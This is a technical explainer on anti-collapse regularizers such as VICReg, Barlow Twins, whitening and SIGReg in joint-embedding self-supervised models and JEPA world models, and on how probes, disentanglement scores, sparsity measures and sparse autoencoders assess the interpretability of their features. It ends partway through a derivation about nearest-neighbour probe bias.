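# How anti-collapse regularizers shape the interpretability of learned features

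## What are anti-collapse regularizers, and why do joint-embedding models need them?

An anti-collapse regularizer is a term in a neural network's training loss that stops the network from giving every input the same output. These terms are used in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data such as images or video. Joint-embedding models need them most. A joint-embedding model turns each input into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and learns by predicting the embedding of one input from that of a related input, without reconstructing the inputs themselves. In 2022, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a family of these models, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), as a basis for agents that plan ahead.

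Researchers introduced the regularizers to make training work, not to make networks easier to understand. But constraining how embeddings spread out also constrains the shape of the space they occupy, which matters when someone later tries to find out what the network has learned. That shape may affect whether a linear formula can recover an object's position from the embedding, whether a single coordinate stands for anything, and whether the features match concepts that people use. The regularizers differ considerably in how tightly they constrain embeddings.

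### Learning from pairs

Start with a photograph. Two random crops of it, with the colours shifted a little, make two views, x and x′. An encoder f, usually a deep network, maps them to embeddings z = f(x) and z′ = f(x′). Training adjusts the encoder's weights to bring the two together, which means reducing

‖z − z′‖²

on average over a batch of photographs. In video the two views are two moments, and their embeddings should usually differ, because things move. A second network, the predictor g, therefore guesses the later embedding from the earlier one, and the loss becomes ‖g(z) − z′‖². Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, write both cases as one formula; the image version simply has a predictor that changes nothing.

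The encoder is meant to keep what the views have in common, such as the dog in the picture, and drop the rest, such as the exact crop. But the loss only measures how well the views' embeddings agree. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every input and the predictor passes it through unchanged, the error is zero, and no useful encoder can do better. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) points out that older training methods have a built-in defence against this. Labels keep different classes apart, and a network trained to reconstruct its input has to retain information about it.

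Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained the same network twice on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, once with a safeguard against collapse and once without. Without the safeguard, the loss dropped almost at once to its lowest possible value, and the network's outputs became the same for every image. A linear classifier fitted to the frozen features then scored 0.1%, which is chance, compared with 67.7% when the safeguard was used. The constant outputs are what prove the collapse, since a run that diverges can also score at chance.

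### Complete and dimensional collapse

Complete collapse occurs when the model gives every input the same embedding. In dimensional collapse, a milder form, embeddings differ from one another but fill only some of the available dimensions. The covariance matrix of a batch of embeddings shows both forms. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of coordinates.

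Take embeddings with only two coordinates, and batches of four. (Dividing by four, rather than the usual three, keeps the numbers round.)

- Point: all four embeddings sit at (0, 0). The covariance matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 0), and collapse is complete.
- Line: two embeddings sit at (1, 1) and two at (−1, −1). The rows are (1, 1) and (1, 1). Each coordinate varies, but the second only copies the first.
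- Square: the embeddings sit at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the identity matrix.

The eigenvalues of the matrix give the variance along its principal directions. They are 2 and 0 for Line, and 1 and 1 for Square. The participation ratio is a common way to summarize how many dimensions are effectively used. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares, which gives 1 for Line and 2 for Square.

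Dimensional collapse is easy to miss because a network with it can still do well on tests. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) reports it in SimCLR, even though SimCLR is a contrastive method, which also pushes the embeddings of different images apart. Some of the 128 singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix fell to zero. The paper's analysis of linear networks gives two causes. First, when the random alterations vary a direction more than the data do, the weights along that direction shrink toward zero. Second, in networks with more than one layer, the small singular values of the weights grow much more slowly than the large ones, so weak directions stay weak even when the alterations are mild. This limits interpretability because no probe can recover a factor from the embedding if that factor varies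 only along a collapsed direction.

### Remedies, from the loosest to the tightest

The loosest remedy puts no condition at all on how embeddings spread. It changes the way training proceeds. The target embedding comes from a second copy of the encoder, the teacher, with weights ξ in place of the student's weights θ. Each step then makes two updates:

θ ← θ − μ ∇θ ‖g(fθ(x)) − fξ(x′)‖²

ξ ← αξ + (1 − α)θ

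In the first line, μ is the step size, and the gradient treats the target as a constant, which is called a stop-gradient. The student can move towards the target, but it cannot reduce the error by pulling the target towards itself. In the second line, the teacher becomes a slow running average of the student. In BYOL (2020), α rose from 0.996 to 1. Chen and He tested the stop-gradient with α = 0, which makes the teacher identical to the current student. This safeguard also needs a trained predictor, and accuracy fell back to 0.1% when they removed it.

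Why this works was a puzzle for years. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, proved that the updates do not in general minimise the original loss, or any other smooth function. They also proved that plain minimisation of the loss always collapses for linear networks, and that the updates generally avoid collapse if they converge. In their own video experiments, however, neither version appeared to converge over 300,000 steps, though accuracy improved for part of the run. The important point here is that the shape of the resulting feature space comes from the training dynamics, not from a designer's choice. Other researchers have found that such methods decorrelate features to some extent, even though no term in the loss rewards it.

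Regularizers do ask. The best known of them, from the years before 2025, is VICReg. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, added two penalties to the squared distance between views. One is a floor under each coordinate's standard deviation:

v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε))

Here Z is the batch, d the number of coordinates and ε a tiny constant. The term penalizes a coordinate only when its standard deviation across the batch is below 1. The square root matters because the gradient of the variance itself is almost zero near collapse, so a floor on the variance would have little effect when it was most needed.

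Point violates this floor, but Line satisfies it, since both of its coordinates have standard deviation 1. Hence the second penalty, on covariance:

c(Z) = (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j

where C is the covariance matrix. It penalises coordinates that rise and fall together. Line now costs 1. On its own this penalty would be useless, because Point has no covariance and costs nothing. Bardes and colleagues gave weights of 25 to the distance between views, 25 to the floor and 1 to the covariance penalty, and applied both penalties to each view separately.

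They had borrowed the decorrelation idea from Barlow Twins, a slightly older method. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, worked with a single matrix that compares the two views. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over the batch, between coordinate i of the first view and coordinate j of the second. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ², with the second sum over i ≠ j

and λ = 0.005. The diagonal term penalises disagreement between the views, and the other term penalises redundancy between coordinates. As Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, observe, both methods push up the diagonal of a matrix, but for different reasons: Barlow Twins wants agreement and VICReg wants spread. Barlow Twins needs no floor because a correlation already divides by the standard deviations, so a network gains nothing by shrinking its outputs.

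If the Barlow Twins loss reaches zero, every diagonal correlation is 1, so the two views' embeddings match exactly after standardising each coordinate. The off-diagonal entries are then correlations between coordinates within a single view, and they are all zero. The ideal solution is therefore fully decorrelated, as in VICReg, and only the scale of each coordinate remains free. Zbontar and colleagues also removed each term in turn. In a shortened training run, the full loss gave 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the diagonal term alone 57.3%, and the off-diagonal term alone 0.1%. Without the off-diagonal term, the features were worse but still useful, as one would expect of a partial collapse.

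Whitening goes one step further. To whiten data is to transform it so that its covariance matrix becomes the identity. Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, required this outright where the later methods only penalise departures from it. For each batch of raw outputs v, with mean μ and covariance Σ, they computed

z = W(v − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

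and then minimised the squared distance between views of the same image, after scaling every z to length 1. Without that constraint the network could bring the views together by bringing everything together. Under it, any direction that shrinks gets stretched out again.

Whitening can cause numerical problems, because a batch like Line has no inverse covariance and a nearly collapsed batch has an unstable one. Ermolov and colleagues therefore split each batch into sub-batches, each with twice as many embeddings as there are coordinates in an embedding, and whitened each one separately. It also matters for interpreting the features that the constraint applies to z, the output of the whitening step. The raw vector v, one step earlier, can have almost any covariance as long as it is not singular.

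### SIGReg: asking for a whole distribution

All the regularizers so far concern means, variances and covariances. SIGReg, short for Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization, concerns the entire distribution. Balestriero and LeCun introduced it in LeJEPA, where the embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution with zero mean and identity covariance, because, they argue, no other serves unknown later tasks as well. Testing directly whether a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is Gaussian is expensive, so SIGReg tests one-dimensional shadows of it:

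1. Draw a set of random directions a, each a vector of length 1. Balestriero and LeCun suggest 1,024 as a starting point, with a new draw at every training step.
2. Project every embedding onto each direction. A batch of N embeddings becomes N numbers h₁, …, h_N per direction, with hₙ = aᵀzₙ.
3. Compute the empirical characteristic function of those numbers, φ̂(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i t hₙ). For each frequency t this is an average of points on the unit circle in the complex plane. Taken over all t, a characteristic function determines its distribution completely.
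4. Measure the distance to the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, exp(−t²/2), with the Epps-Pulley statistic, N ∫ |φ̂(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt. The weight w(t) is itself bell-shaped, so low frequencies count most. In practice a sum over 17 values of t between −5 and 5 replaces the integral.
5. Average the statistic over the directions. That average is the penalty.

We can compute the statistic for the toy batches, leaving out the factor N and setting w(t) = exp(−t²/2). For Point, every projection is zero, so φ̂(t) = 1 at all frequencies and the integral is about 0.41. Line gives the same value when projected onto the direction perpendicular to it. Square, which passes every covariance test, has projections of 1 and −1 along its first axis, so φ̂(t) = cos t and the integral is about 0.11. Along its diagonal, the projections are √2, 0, 0 and −√2, which are much closer to a bell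 shape, and the integral is only 0.006, so a test along a single direction can almost entirely miss that a batch isn't Gaussian.

The Cramér-Wold theorem justifies using many directions: two distributions in d dimensions are the same exactly when all their one-dimensional projections are the same. Balestriero and LeCun prove the version they need, which uses unit vectors. If the statistic were zero in every direction, the embeddings would have to be isotropic Gaussian.

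No training run checks every direction. Balestriero and LeCun address this with two arguments. If the distribution of embeddings is smooth, a match along a limited number of directions bounds the mismatch along the others. And because the directions change at every step, a long run covers far more of them than any one batch does. They tested this on synthetic data, using Gaussian points in 512 dimensions with two of the coordinates bent into an X shape. With only 16 directions per step, gradient descent on SIGReg still unfolded those two coordinates. The points in that test could move freely, but an encoder has less freedom, so how closely trained networks match the target has to be measured.

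Step 4 could instead use a cruder test that checks only for mean 0 and standard deviation 1 along each direction. The variance along a is aᵀCa, and if that equals 1 for every unit vector a, then the covariance matrix C is the identity. Balestriero and LeCun show that this recovers VICReg in the limit of many directions. They advise against it because no finite list of moments (mean, variance, skewness and so on) determines a distribution, and adding higher moments makes the gradients unstable. The Epps-Pulley statistic has bounded gradients whatever the data. In principle, the procedure could also use targets other than the Gaussian, including sparse ones.

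LeJEPA's loss is (1 − λ) times the prediction error plus λ times SIGReg, with a suggested default of λ = 0.05. LeJEPA uses no teacher and no stop-gradient.

The constraints form a chain. A match to the isotropic Gaussian entails identity covariance, which is whitening. Whitening entails decorrelation and unit variance, and unit variance meets VICReg's floor. None of these steps works backwards:

| Batch | Variance-floor penalty | Covariance penalty | Identity covariance | Isotropic Gaussian |
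|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Line | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| Square | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Large Gaussian sample | about 0 | about 0 | nearly | yes |

The X figure shows more clearly than Square that uncorrelated features can still depend heavily on each other. Each of its two coordinates follows a standard Gaussian on its own, and the covariance matrix is the identity, yet one coordinate largely determines the size of the other. A regularizer that uses only covariance cannot detect this dependence.

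The chain describes what holds when each penalty reaches its minimum. All of the penalties except hard whitening are soft, so training trades them off against the prediction error and can leave them some way above their minimums.

### The projector

Most joint-embedding image models put another network, called a projector, between the encoder and the loss. The projector has few layers, but they are often very wide. In Barlow Twins, the encoder has 2,048 outputs and the projector has three layers of 8,192 units each. The loss, including the regularizer, acts on the projector's output. After training, researchers usually discard the projector and use the encoder's output as the features.

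Bardes and colleagues use a network they call an expander for two purposes. It removes information that differs between the two views, so the encoder does not have to. It also expands the features non-linearly, so that decorrelating the expanded vector reduces dependencies between the original features, not only their correlations.

The evidence that projectors help is fairly consistent. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with and without a projector, and found dimensional collapse in the encoder's output only without one. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern across methods, with varying degrees of collapse after the projector and none before it. Terver and colleagues found that removing the projector lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, from 91.0% to 87.8% with SIGReg and from 90.1% to 87.3% with VICReg. SIGReg worked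 best when the projector's final layer had 128 units, and VICReg when it had 1,024.

The regularizer decorrelates the projector's output, or makes it Gaussian, but researchers discard that output after training. They interpret the encoder's output instead, and because the projector is non-linear, it can produce a white output from skewed, correlated features. Bardes and colleagues report that decorrelating the projector's output also decorrelates the encoder's, but they describe this effect as non-trivial, and the loss does not guarantee it. Anyone who claims that a regularizer makes features easier to interpret therefore has to specify which layer they mean.

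### From images to world models

An agent that plans needs to know what its actions would do. A JEPA world model supplies this by giving the action to the predictor as a further input. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a compact example. An encoder turns each video frame into a latent zₜ, a vector of 192 numbers that represents the current state. The predictor takes recent latents and actions and outputs a guess ẑₜ₊₁ at the next latent. The loss is

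‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

with λ = 0.1. The first term alone would collapse for the same reason as before, since a world in which nothing ever changes is perfectly predictable. SIGReg acts across the batch, separately at each time step, and gradients flow through both sides of the prediction error.

LeWorldModel also has a projection step after the encoder, but for a different reason. The encoder's last layer normalises each vector, which hinders SIGReg, so a one-layer network follows to undo the restriction. LeWorldModel keeps the projected latent for the predictor and planner to use. SIGReg acts on that same latent, so it directly shapes the space an auditor would want to read.

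The closest earlier method, PLDM, used VICReg's penalties instead. Its loss had seven terms: prediction error, variance, covariance, versions of variance and covariance computed over time within a trajectory, a penalty on large jumps between successive latents, and an inverse dynamics term. The inverse dynamics term requires that one can infer the action from two successive latents. PLDM had six weights to tune, compared with one in LeWorldModel.

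Some of the extra terms strongly affect performance. Terver and colleagues trained a similar model for a navigation task in which the position of a wall changes at random. Their best version reached the goal in 97% of trials. Removing the inverse dynamics term cut success to 1%, even with the variance and covariance penalties still in place. They attribute the drop to spurious correlations. A plausible mechanism is that the encoder can record the layout of the rooms and ignore the agent. The layout differs between episodes, which satisfies the variance floor, and stays fixed within each episode, which makes it trivial to predict. Anti-collapse penalties allow this because they require embeddings to vary without specifying what the variation must represent.

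After training, LeWorldModel plans entirely in latent space. It encodes the current frame and an image of the goal, samples 300 candidate action sequences, and uses the predictor to roll each one forward. It scores each sequence by the squared distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² between the last predicted latent and the goal's latent, keeps the best 30, samples new candidates around them, and repeats. This distance is the planner's only measure of progress, so two states that are close in latent space get similar scores even if they are far apart in the real task.

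## In what senses can a feature space be interpretable, and how is each measured?

"Interpretable" can mean four things when applied to a feature space. Suppose a world model of a robot arm pushing a block encodes each frame as a latent of 192 numbers. The word could mean that a weighted sum of all 192 gives the block's position, or that a single coordinate, say the 17th, is the block's horizontal position. It could also mean that only a dozen coordinates are nonzero in any one frame, or that a person looking at the frames where a feature is large can say what they have in common, such as the gripper touching the block.

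If one coordinate varies linearly with a factor, a weighted sum of coordinates can also recover that factor. Otherwise the properties are largely independent. The block's position can be spread across all 192 coordinates, with none of them ever zero or meaningful to a person, and a sparse code can still be noise. A regularizer may therefore improve one property and harm another.

### Linear probes

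A linear probe is a regression on frozen features. A researcher runs the trained encoder on frames for which the true value s of some factor is known, usually from a simulator, and fits weights w and an intercept b so that ŝ = wᵀz + b comes close to s. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

where s̄ is the average of s. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On the frames used for fitting, a least-squares probe cannot score below 0, because it could always set w to zero. On new frames it can. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1 and the probe predicts 1, 0 and −1, the squared errors add up to 8 against a total of 2, and R² is −3. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, report an average of −0.92 for the pose of a resting block under one regularizer. A negative score means that the fitted relation failed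 to carry over. It does not quite prove that the information is missing, particularly when the fit rests on few distinct poses.

How frames are split between fitting and testing matters a great deal in video. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split gives almost every test frame a near-copy among the frames used for fitting, and the probe can score well by recognising the episode. Ren and colleagues use separate episodes for each. They fit on 15 episodes and test on 6 for the block-pushing task, and fit on 18 and test on 7 for a task in which a gripper moves a cube.

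Most probes also include a ridge penalty, λ‖w‖², which discourages large weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out its effect along each principal direction of the features. With n samples, the weight on a direction is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where σ² is the variance of the features along that direction and cov is their covariance with the factor. With 1,000 frames and λ = 1, the penalty hardly touches a direction of variance 1, but it halves the weight on a direction of variance 0.001. So a ridge score depends partly on how widely the features spread, which is exactly what anti-collapse regularizers control. Comparing two regularizers at one fixed penalty is not entirely fair, and trying several penalties for each model is safer.

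The natural control for a high probe score is an untrained encoder of the same architecture, because *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which probes recovered a good deal from networks with random weights. Ren and colleagues used this control for a model trained on simulated walks through a real city block. Probes on the untrained encoder missed the walker's position by 25.9 metres, barely better than guessing the average position, while probes on their best trained encoder missed by 1.6 metres, so training clearly accounts for the difference.

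A second control is to run the same linear probe on raw pixels. In a top-down view of a maze with one white dot on black, the dot's position is already a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, so a perfect probe score on the latent would only show that the encoder had preserved the position. In a first-person view, no such sum exists, so the same score would show that the encoder had made the position linearly readable.

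A third control checks how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and defined selectivity as the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones. Belinkov notes that linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than non-linear ones, which is one reason to prefer them, although they miss factors encoded along a curve in feature space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also describes graded measures of decodability, such as how much data a probe needs.

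### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the output of a vision transformer trained to count objects. They copied the internal activity at one object's location from an image with two objects into an image with one, and checked whether the network's count changed. In the last layers, probes at object locations recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying did not change the network's count. In the middle layers, copying changed the count even though the probes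 did poorly.

The ridge formula shows one way this happens. In 1,000 samples, a direction unrelated to the factor will still have a small covariance with it by chance, and without a penalty the probe divides that covariance by the direction's variance. If the factor and the direction both have standard deviation 1, the typical weight is about 0.03. If the direction's standard deviation is instead 0.01, the weight is about 3. This large weight hardly hurts the prediction because it multiplies tiny numbers, but the probe now points mostly along directions in which the network's features barely vary.

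Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, an older language model, by training probes to predict people's birth years. They then swapped the component along each probe's direction between prompts about two people, and measured the squared error between the model's answer and the second person's birth decade. The error was 13.7 for the unpenalised probe, the same as with no swap, 7.1 for the best ridge probe, and 6.4 for a direction trained directly on the outcome of swaps. Held-out testing revealed the problem with the unpenalised probe in Llama but not in a small transformer, where that probe predicted new data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet swapping along its direction still had no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty using the swap results, so ridge regression alone does not guarantee a direction that affects the output.

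*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a related test that removes the probed direction and measures the change in behaviour. Variance matters directly for a planner that ranks plans by squared latent distance. A probe might recover the block's position perfectly from a direction with variance 0.001, but the direction would add very little to that distance, even though the predictor could still depend on the direction.

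### Single coordinates

The simplest test of axis alignment is to fit each factor from one coordinate at a time and keep the best R². If a probe on all coordinates scores 0.95 and the best single coordinate scores 0.1, the factor is present but spread across coordinates. Rotating the latent leaves the full probe's score unchanged but can completely change the single-coordinate scores. The full probe is therefore the right test for guarantees that hold only up to a rotation, such as the one proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026).

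Several scores summarise the whole table of coordinates and factors:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs coordinates with factors one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest correlations, and averages them.
- DCI disentanglement starts from a probe and asks how each coordinate's importance divides among the factors. A coordinate's score is 1 minus the normalised entropy of those shares. With two factors, shares of 1 and 0 give a score of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53, and equal shares give 0. The average weights coordinates by their total importance. The companion score, completeness, does the same for each factor across coordinates, as *LatentVerse* (2026) sets out.
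- The mutual information gap takes, for each factor, the coordinate that carries most information about it, subtracts the runner-up's information, and divides by the factor's entropy. It usually requires cutting continuous coordinates into bins; *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses 20.

These scores can be badly misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial codes whose relation to the true factors was known exactly, so any wrong score was due to the metric. When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC was as high as 0.97 for codes that mixed all of them together. DCI disentanglement was perfect for a code that had lost nine of ten factors, because it measures only whether each remaining coordinate encodes a single factor. Both metrics were also unreliable for codes with more coordinates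 than factors.

Joshi and colleagues also found that random codes get an MCC of order √(2 log m / n), for m coordinates and n samples. For a latent with 192 coordinates, that is roughly 0.1 with 1,000 samples and 0.3 with 100. Full-probe R² was the most reliable metric, but like the others it can't show whether a code with missing factors has lost information or only left out redundant factors.

The scores can also rank models differently. On 3DShapes, a set of rendered objects, *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) ranks one model first by DCI and another first by the mutual information gap. A single score is therefore weak evidence of "better disentanglement", and the table of per-coordinate scores is worth checking.

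### Sparsity

Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, use two measures for a feature vector x with D coordinates. One is the fraction of entries that are not zero, averaged over inputs. The other is the average of

(1/D) · ‖x‖₁² / ‖x‖₂²

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖x‖₂² the sum of squares. It runs from 1/D, when a single entry carries everything, to 1, when all entries have the same size. The vector (3, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.25 on both. For (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the fraction of non-zero entries jumps to 1, while the ratio only rises to 0.30. The fraction is brittle for features that are merely small, and the ratio gives no assurance of exact zeros.

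Vectors drawn from an isotropic Gaussian have no zero entries, and in high dimensions their ratio is close to 2/π, or 0.637. Kuang and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.6365 for LeJEPA and 0.795 for VICReg, and every entry was non-zero in both.

Neither measure distinguishes a sparse code from a collapsed one. If the same ten coordinates are active for every input and the other 182 are always zero, the active fraction is only 0.05, but this is dimensional collapse. So one also has to check that different inputs activate different coordinates. When they do, the support (the set of active coordinates) can itself carry information. In the sparse world model of *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026), for example, it gives the zone of the room an agent is in.

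### Features that people can name

Researchers usually work out what a feature means to a person by collecting the inputs on which it is largest and looking for what they share. This is quick but can mislead, because the top twenty frames may all show the gripper touching the block while thousands of weaker activations show something else. When there are many features, a language model can write the descriptions. Researchers commonly check a description by giving it alone to another model and testing whether that model can predict which inputs activate the feature. A vague description can pass this test if the comparison inputs are too easy to rule out.

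A feature need not be a single coordinate. Networks can store more features than they have coordinates by giving the features overlapping directions, which works as long as few are active together. Researchers call this superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) points out that coordinates can also mix concepts simply because the features are rotated relative to the axes.

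A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions after training. It takes a frozen feature vector z and computes a longer code u and a reconstruction r:

u = ReLU(W_enc (z − b_dec) + b_enc)

r = W_dec u + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and u gives the amount of each. Training minimises ‖z − r‖² + λ‖u‖₁, so the network learns to rebuild z from few directions. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of u. For example, one frame's latent might become 2.1 times direction 340 plus 0.8 times direction 1,207. To interpret direction 340, a person would look at the frames where entry 340 is largest.

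Sparse autoencoders are trained for reconstruction and sparsity, so their features become meaningful only as a by-product. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested how often this happens. They generated 768-dimensional vectors from 16,384 known directions and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. The kind that best recovered the true directions reconstructed the data poorly, while one that selected its directions one at a time reconstructed the data well without learning the true ones. None was perfect, even though the data was designed to meet the method's assumptions.

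Other well-known failures include entries that never activate and absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, the "dog" entry does not activate on golden retrievers because the golden retriever entry already includes the dog direction. When the concept is known in advance, ordinary supervised probes often detect it better than dictionary entries do. A feature with a clear name may also have no effect on behaviour, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) explicitly warns.

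### Dimensions, distances and paths

All of this concerns the content of a latent. A planner also depends on its geometry, for which three measures are common.

The participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions, is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1, it is 4²/4 = 4. For 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 4²/13.72, or about 1.17. The three weak directions add little to the ratio, though a probe may still be able to read information from them.

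A high participation ratio does not show that the dimensions hold anything useful. Ren and colleagues prove this with two linear encoders, one that captures the true signal and one that captures only noise. Their covariance matrices are identical up to scale, so their participation ratios are equal. A probe does distinguish them, scoring 0.92 on the first encoder and 0 on the second when the signal has variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.3.

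Distance rank correlation compares latent distances with true ones. The researcher ranks many pairs of states by latent distance and again by distance in the task, then correlates the two rankings. In a maze, the true distance is the shortest path, so two points on either side of a wall count as far apart. Because the measure uses ranks, stretching the latent distances doesn't change the score as long as their order stays the same. But most random pairs are far apart, and they dominate the score. In one of Ren and colleagues' mazes, a model trained with a stop-gradient scored 0.68 over all pairs and 0.86 over pairs at most one maze cell apart. With an added penalty on curved paths, the first score rose to 0.95 and the second fell to 0.67.

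To measure the jaggedness of a latent path, Ren and colleagues encode a smooth movement, such as a route through the maze, and divide the length of the resulting path by its length after a nine-step moving average. A straight path scores 1. A path that moves forward by 1 at each step while shifting 2 to one side and back on alternate steps scores about 2.2. In their maze and arm-reaching tasks, the three methods with the most jagged paths were also the three worst planners, whereas the rank correlation over all pairs did not track success. However, a latent that records the arm and ignores the block can still trace a perfectly smooth path, so smoothness is not evidence of what the latent contains.

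## Why would evenly spread features be easier to read with a linear probe?

With unlimited data and no penalty on the weights, a linear probe does as well on features with variances of 1 and 0.000001 as on features with equal variances. Suppose a probe wᵀz reads a block's position from a latent z, and we replace z with Az, where A is any invertible matrix. A probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw makes the same predictions from the new latent, because ((A⁻¹)ᵀw)ᵀAz = wᵀz. Whitening, which spreads features evenly, is a map of this kind whenever the covariance matrix is not singular. The probe loses information only in directions that have no variance at all.

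Even with only 1,000 frames, ordinary least squares gives the same predictions before and after whitening, as long as there are more frames than coordinates. Spread starts to matter when the fitting method favors small weights, because a low-variance direction needs a large weight. A ridge penalty favors small weights explicitly. When there are fewer frames than coordinates, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and standard software returns the shortest one. Gradient descent has a similar effect if it stops early. With step size η, each step removes a fraction ησ² of the remaining error in the weight on a direction of variance σ². With η = 1, a single step finds the weight on a direction of variance 1, while 100 steps recover only 63% of the weight on a direction of variance 0.01.

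### A weak direction under a ridge penalty

Suppose a factor depends, without noise, on a single direction of the features, and that direction has variance σ² = 0.01. By the ridge formula from the previous section, the fitted weight is σ²/(σ² + λ/n) times the true weight. With a penalty of λ = 100 and n = 1,000 frames, λ/n is 0.1, so the fitted weight is 0.01/0.11 = 0.09 of the true weight and R² is 1 − 0.91² = 0.17. If we rescale the direction to variance 1, the fitted weight is 1/1.1 = 0.91 of the true weight and R² is 0.99. Both versions contain the same information, but someone who saw only the R² of 0.17 might conclude that the model barely represents the factor.

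The penalty can also make the probe point in the wrong direction. Suppose a factor has equal true weights on two directions with variances 1.99 and 0.01. The penalty shrinks the fitted weights to 0.95 and 0.09 times their true values, so the probe points about 40 degrees away from the correct direction. If the variances were equal, both weights would shrink by the same proportion and the probe would point in exactly the correct direction.

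One remedy is a smaller penalty. At λ/n = 0.001, the weak direction gets an R² of 0.99 without any rescaling. But with noisy labels and few frames, a smaller penalty also lets in more noise from every other direction. The other remedy is to whiten the features after training, before fitting the probe. This needs only the covariance matrix, which one can estimate from the usually plentiful unlabelled frames. So if no direction has collapsed, whitening can give linear probes much of the benefit that a regularizer could provide by spreading features evenly.

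### The argument for an isotropic Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun compare two sets of features that span the same space and have the same total variance, but only one set has equal variance in every direction. They prove in their first lemma that, under a ridge penalty, there is always some task for which the uneven features give a more biased probe than the even ones. Their proof uses a task whose true weights lie along the direction in which the uneven features vary least, as in the example above.

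The second lemma concerns a probe without a penalty. If the labels have noise of variance τ², the fitted weights vary from one training sample to the next, with a total variance of

(τ²/n) Σₖ 1/σₖ²

where σₖ² is the variance of the features along direction k. For a fixed total, the sum is smallest when all the σₖ² are equal. It is 2 for variances of 1 and 1, and 100.5 for variances of 1.99 and 0.01. To illustrate the effect, Balestriero and LeCun repeatedly drew 100 training points for a two-class task, and the fitted boundary moved around far more in the uneven space.

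This lemma is about the probe's weights and doesn't imply worse predictions. The error in the weight on direction k has variance τ²/(nσₖ²), but that weight multiplies a feature of variance σₖ², so each direction adds about τ²/n to the prediction error, however small σₖ² is. Unstable weights are still a problem for anyone who treats the probe's weight vector as the direction that represents a concept, for example to edit the latent along it.

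Equal variances are all that either lemma requires. Square, the batch of four points from the first section, meets that condition as well as a Gaussian does. The case for a Gaussian shape comes from probes that are not linear. One is a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts the label at a point q by averaging the labels of all training points within a distance r. If the density of points and the target both rise towards the same side of q, the average includes too many high labels. For small r, the bias is approximately

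r²/(d + 2) · (∇η(q)·∇log p(q) + ½Δη(q))

where η is the target, p is the density of the embeddings, d is their dimension and Δη measures the target's curvature. After squaring this and averaging over all points, the part that depends on the density is proportional to

J(p) = ∫ ‖∇log p(z)‖² p(z) dz

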